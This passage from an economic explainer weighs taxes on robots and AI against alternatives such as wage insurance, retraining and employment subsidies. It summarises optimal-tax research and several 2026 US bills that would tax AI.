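| Wages include rents | Subsidise those jobs, or charge firms the rent when a machine takes one over | A higher minimum wage |
| Taxes favour machines | Cut taxes on labour, and stop subsidising machines bought with debt | A higher tax on profits |
| Firms ignore their rivals' lost customers | Charge for each automated task, or replace displaced workers' income | Equal payments to everybody |
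| Displaced workers cannot borrow | Loans, insurance or benefits, or else a temporary automation tax | A permanent robot tax |
| Research favours automation | Fund the neglected kinds of technology | A tax on using machines in one country |
| Workers get little of the gain | Income taxes and transfers | Banning the machines |

A higher tax on profits can even make machines cheaper. The bakery that borrowed to buy a packing robot paid 18,950 dollars for a year's use of it when the tax on profits was 21 per cent. At 35 per cent, its deductions for the price and the interest would be worth more, and a year's use would cost 18,250 dollars.

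A charge on robots can also do harm if it covers the wrong jobs. Suppose the 6-dollar charge applies to every robot, including one that costs 10 dollars an hour and replaces a worker whose 14-dollar wage includes no rent. The robot then costs the firm 16 dollars an hour, so the firm keeps the worker and society loses 4 dollars an hour.

### The classic case against taxing machines

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem. It holds that a government should not tax the goods that firms buy from one another, even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort people's choices. Robots are such goods, since firms make them for other firms and not for households.

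A government that wants to move income from engineers to packers could tax robots. This would raise packers' pay relative to engineers', but firms would then produce less with the same resources. If the government can tax engineers' and packers' wages at different rates, it can move the same income without making production less efficient.

The theorem requires enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. Real governments don't have them, because an income tax depends on how much people earn and not on what work they do. Suppose packers earn 20 dollars an hour and engineers earn 40. Packers who work 40 hours a week earn 800 dollars. If the government treats people who earn 800 dollars a week generously, an engineer can get the same treatment by working only 20 hours. Now suppose a robot tax raises packers' pay to 21 dollars an hour and lowers engineers' to 38. Packers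 then earn 840 dollars a week, and an engineer would have to work about 22 hours to match them. Cutting their hours is then less tempting for engineers, so the government can give packers more.

A robot tax can change the relative pay of packers and engineers only if they are imperfect substitutes. If one engineer could always replace two packers, the tax could not change their relative pay, and the theorem would hold again. The theorem also assumes that markets otherwise work well, so worker rents and borrowing limits are separate reasons to depart from it.

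### Taxing robots until today's workers retire

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) calculates how large a tax on robots should be and how long it should last. In its model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. Workers choose one kind of job before they start work and can never switch. The government cares equally about all workers but can see only what each one earns. The paper fits the model to American pay and occupations between 1987 and 2017.

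The next table gives the best tax as a percentage of a robot's price. It also shows how much, under the best policy, workers in other jobs earn for each dollar a routine worker earns.

| | 2018–2027 | 2028–2037 | 2038–2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots get cheaper at their recent pace: tax | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Pay in other jobs per routine dollar | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| Robots get cheaper as fast as computers did: tax | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
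| Pay in other jobs per routine dollar | 1.36 | 2.79 | 5.12 |

The robot tax protects people who chose routine work before anyone knew how cheap robots would become. It falls to zero once they retire. The government, however, makes routine work less attractive to young people, so 88 per cent of new workers train for other jobs in the first decade, up from 71 per cent under current taxes. For comparison, Rebelo and colleagues calculate that the American tax on equipment after the 2017 reform amounted to 1.8 per cent of a robot's price.

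When robots get cheaper quickly, pay gaps become very large, yet the robot tax almost disappears after ten years. The tax shrinks partly because cheaper robots make it more wasteful to discourage firms from using them. It also becomes efficient for routine workers to work fewer hours, so raising their hourly pay helps them less.

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. That reason does not apply in this model, because automation raises output and total tax revenue.

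The result that the tax should end assumes that young people can train for work that machines make more valuable. In 2014, Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici used a model without that training option or technical progress and found instead that the tax on equipment should rise over time and be highest in the long run. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) extends their approach and finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. If AI learns new kinds of work faster than people can train for them, the case for a temporary tax could last a long time.

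The plan also depends on young people believing the government's promise not to rescue them if they choose routine work. When some of them choose it anyway, a later government will be tempted to break that promise and tax robots again on their behalf.

### Working out the tax from wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid modelling what robots do. They show that the best tax on robots depends mainly on how robots change the gaps between wages. Their approximate formula adds up, over all wage levels,

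*T* × (*E*/*R*) × ε/(1 + ε) × *g*

where *T* is the income tax rate on an extra dollar, *E* is what people at that wage level earn in total, and *R* is the country's spending on robots. The elasticity ε measures how much more people work when their pay rises by 1 per cent, and *g* is the percentage by which the wage gap at that level widens when the number of robots rises by 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the government taxes robots and adjusts the income tax to keep wellbeing the same at every point in the income distribution. Narrower wage gaps lead people to work a little more, and the gain is the extra income tax they pay. The robot tax would be zero if there were no income tax, or if robots changed all wages in the same proportion. If a technology narrows wage gaps, the formula gives a subsidy. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* cites evidence that AI may be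 narrowing them.

Costinot and Werning took *g* from Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of American towns, set ε at 0.5, and put total labour earnings at 245 times spending on robots. With these values, the best tax is 4.3 per cent of a robot's price, and other assumptions give between 3.8 and 6.4 per cent. The same method gives a tariff of about 0.1 per cent on Chinese imports. The tariff is lower because imports changed relative wages about as much as robots did, but Americans spent roughly nine times as much on them, so each dollar spent on imports changed wages less.

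These figures come from the April 2022 draft. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT article about the published version, gives a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent. MIT IDE's *When robots proliferate should protectionism prevail* reported the same range from an earlier draft, so Dizikes may have repeated an old figure.

In a simplified version of the model, the best tax on machines falls as they improve, even though inequality rises, because each additional machine changes wages less. Costinot and Werning also consider an income tax fixed at a flat 27 per cent when a different tax would be better. In that case, the best policy on machines ranges from a subsidy of 11 per cent to a tax of 126 per cent, depending on how much the government cares about the poorest. The gain from that policy is tiny compared with the gain from correcting the income tax.

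Both teams assume competitive markets in which wages contain no rents, so the taxes in their models only redistribute income. If automation also wastes resources, the right tax is higher, but they don't estimate by how much.

### Helping workers instead of taxing machines

Cutting taxes on labour or subsidising employment doesn't require officials to identify robots, but it is expensive. A 6-dollar subsidy for warehouse jobs also goes to the many jobs that no robot threatens, while a charge on robots raises money.

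Fornaro and Wolf find another advantage of employment subsidies. In their model, workers spend all their wages and the owners of capital save much of their income, so automation can reduce total spending and cause a slump. The central bank can prevent the slump by cutting interest rates, but it faces two difficulties. First, real wages must initially fall to keep everyone employed, and because employers rarely cut dollar wages, prices have to rise instead. Second, weak spending by workers may later push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. An employment subsidy helps with both because it lowers firms' costs and raises workers' incomes.

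The case for taxing machines because displaced workers spend less is weaker if the central bank and the treasury can restore that spending, since society can then keep the cheaper production as well. Fornaro and Wolf do not think a slump is the most likely outcome.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old and new pay. If it covered half the gap, a warehouse worker who moved from a 20-dollar-an-hour job to a 14-dollar one would receive 17 dollars an hour for a year or two. Unlike unemployment benefits, it rewards people for taking a new job quickly. Wage insurance replaces income when workers most need it, but it does not stop firms from buying wasteful robots.

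Retraining can make the same robot worthwhile. If a course raises what the worker can produce elsewhere from 14 to 18 dollars an hour, replacing the worker with a robot that costs 17 dollars an hour adds a dollar an hour to output, net of the robot's cost but before subtracting the cost of the course. Retraining works less well for older workers because they have fewer years left to use a new skill.

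Public research money influences inventors directly, while a robot tax in one country barely affects them because machine makers sell worldwide. Officials would still find it hard to choose the right research, as they would with any policy that steers innovation.

Another policy would give workers a say before a firm installs a machine. A worker could then take a pay cut to keep out the 17-dollar robot, as in the earlier example of a union that negotiates over jobs. When the robot costs 12 dollars, the firm gains 8 and the worker loses 6, so the firm could pay the worker 7 to agree. Bargaining would stop the wasteful machine and allow the useful one, and no official would need to know what either costs. But it would leave out customers and the people the firm would have hired next year. Well-paid workers with a veto might also block useful machines instead of accepting payment.

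### Taxing machines in practice

A tax authority can see what firms buy, but not which tasks the purchases automate. Industrial robots are fairly easy to identify as automation, but software is much harder to classify because a translation agency may use the same program to replace one translator and help another. A tax on the program discourages both uses, although only the first displaces a worker.

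Relying on firms to report whether they replaced workers is no easier. Much of the evidence on AI concerns young people whom firms never hired, and a firm can always say that it hired fewer people because sales were weak.

A country that taxes machines when its neighbours don't may also lose work to them. Some of the sales that French firms gained after buying robots probably came from foreign rivals. If France had taxed the robots, a plant in another country could have bought them and taken the orders, and the French workers would have lost their jobs anyway. The risk is smaller for work that has to be done near the customer, such as cleaning hospitals. Software can run on servers anywhere, so a tax on AI would have to apply to the firms that use it as well as the companies that sell it.

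The automation tax in the model of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo barely reduced output, because it stopped only the machines that saved firms the least money. A real tax would also fall on machines that save more, and would probably reduce output more.

Lobbying would shape the details. One version of Costinot and Werning's tax formula includes a weight for how much the government cares about each group. It simplifies to a standard formula for the tariffs a government sets under pressure from organised industries, in which the weights reflect political influence instead of concern for the poor. An economist who saw only the tax rate could not easily tell whether the government was helping displaced workers or rewarding its political allies.

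### What governments have done and proposed

South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2017, when it reduced but did not eliminate a tax credit for firms that invest in automation. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one, according to Dizikes. The United States, by contrast, made the full immediate deduction for equipment permanent in 2025.

American politicians have since proposed several taxes on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would place an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" (Office of Sen. Sanders, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*). A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 would tax the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The rates in the table come from PRIA's summary of that bill, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection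 Act*. *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan. Senator Ron Wyden's bills are covered in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) and *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026).

| Sponsor | Tax | Help for workers and the public |
|---|---|---|
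| Sanders, June 2026 | Half the shares of AI companies with sales above $200 million, once | Yearly payments from a public fund |
| Casar, August 2026 | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI sales, whichever is more | Grants to create jobs in areas such as child care and housing |
| Kelly, September 2026 | Digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Job programmes, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of pay for 26 weeks |
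| Wyden, October 2026 | Data centres, which would also lose some tax breaks | Unemployment benefits for 52 weeks if joblessness jumps |

These taxes would raise money but do little to change which jobs firms automate. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel the tax break for automation. But if software does an hour of an office clerk's work for 1.50 dollars, a 2 per cent tax adds only 3 cents, far less than the clerk's rent of 6 dollars in the earlier example. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, prices drop by 2 per cent in about three days, enough to offset the tax.

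Casar's bill tries to tax firms that run free, downloadable models themselves. They would owe the tax if they used the model to reduce workforce costs, but it is hard to prove why a firm employs fewer people. The tax rate would also rise with unemployment. This resembles Beraja and Zorzi's temporary tax, except that the rate would also rise in recessions unrelated to AI.

Sanders's bill would share the gains but, like a tax on profits, would not change most firms' reasons to automate. The government would hold voting shares in the companies that develop AI, so it might influence what they build. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, lists worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency among the goals the fund's commissioners would have to promote. These goals will often conflict.

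The unemployment benefits in the Kelly and Wyden bills match a market failure more closely, because they give displaced workers money while they cannot borrow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that any insurance that replaces displaced workers' income also reduces the damage to other firms' sales. But the transition in Beraja and Zorzi's model lasts decades, and changing occupation can take years, so 26 or even 52 weeks of benefits would cover only the start.

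Other proposals concern training and information. BillTrack50's summary of the *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) describes a tax credit for 30 per cent of what firms spend on teaching employees to use AI, up to 2,500 dollars per employee a year. The credit fits Brynjolfsson's argument that firms train too little because trained staff can leave, but it does nothing for workers who have already lost their jobs. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would add disclosures to the notices that employers must give before large layoffs and order a study of rapid assistance for workers displaced by AI. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics 20 million dollars a year from 2027 to 2031 to study how AI affects pay, hours and temporary work as well as job losses.
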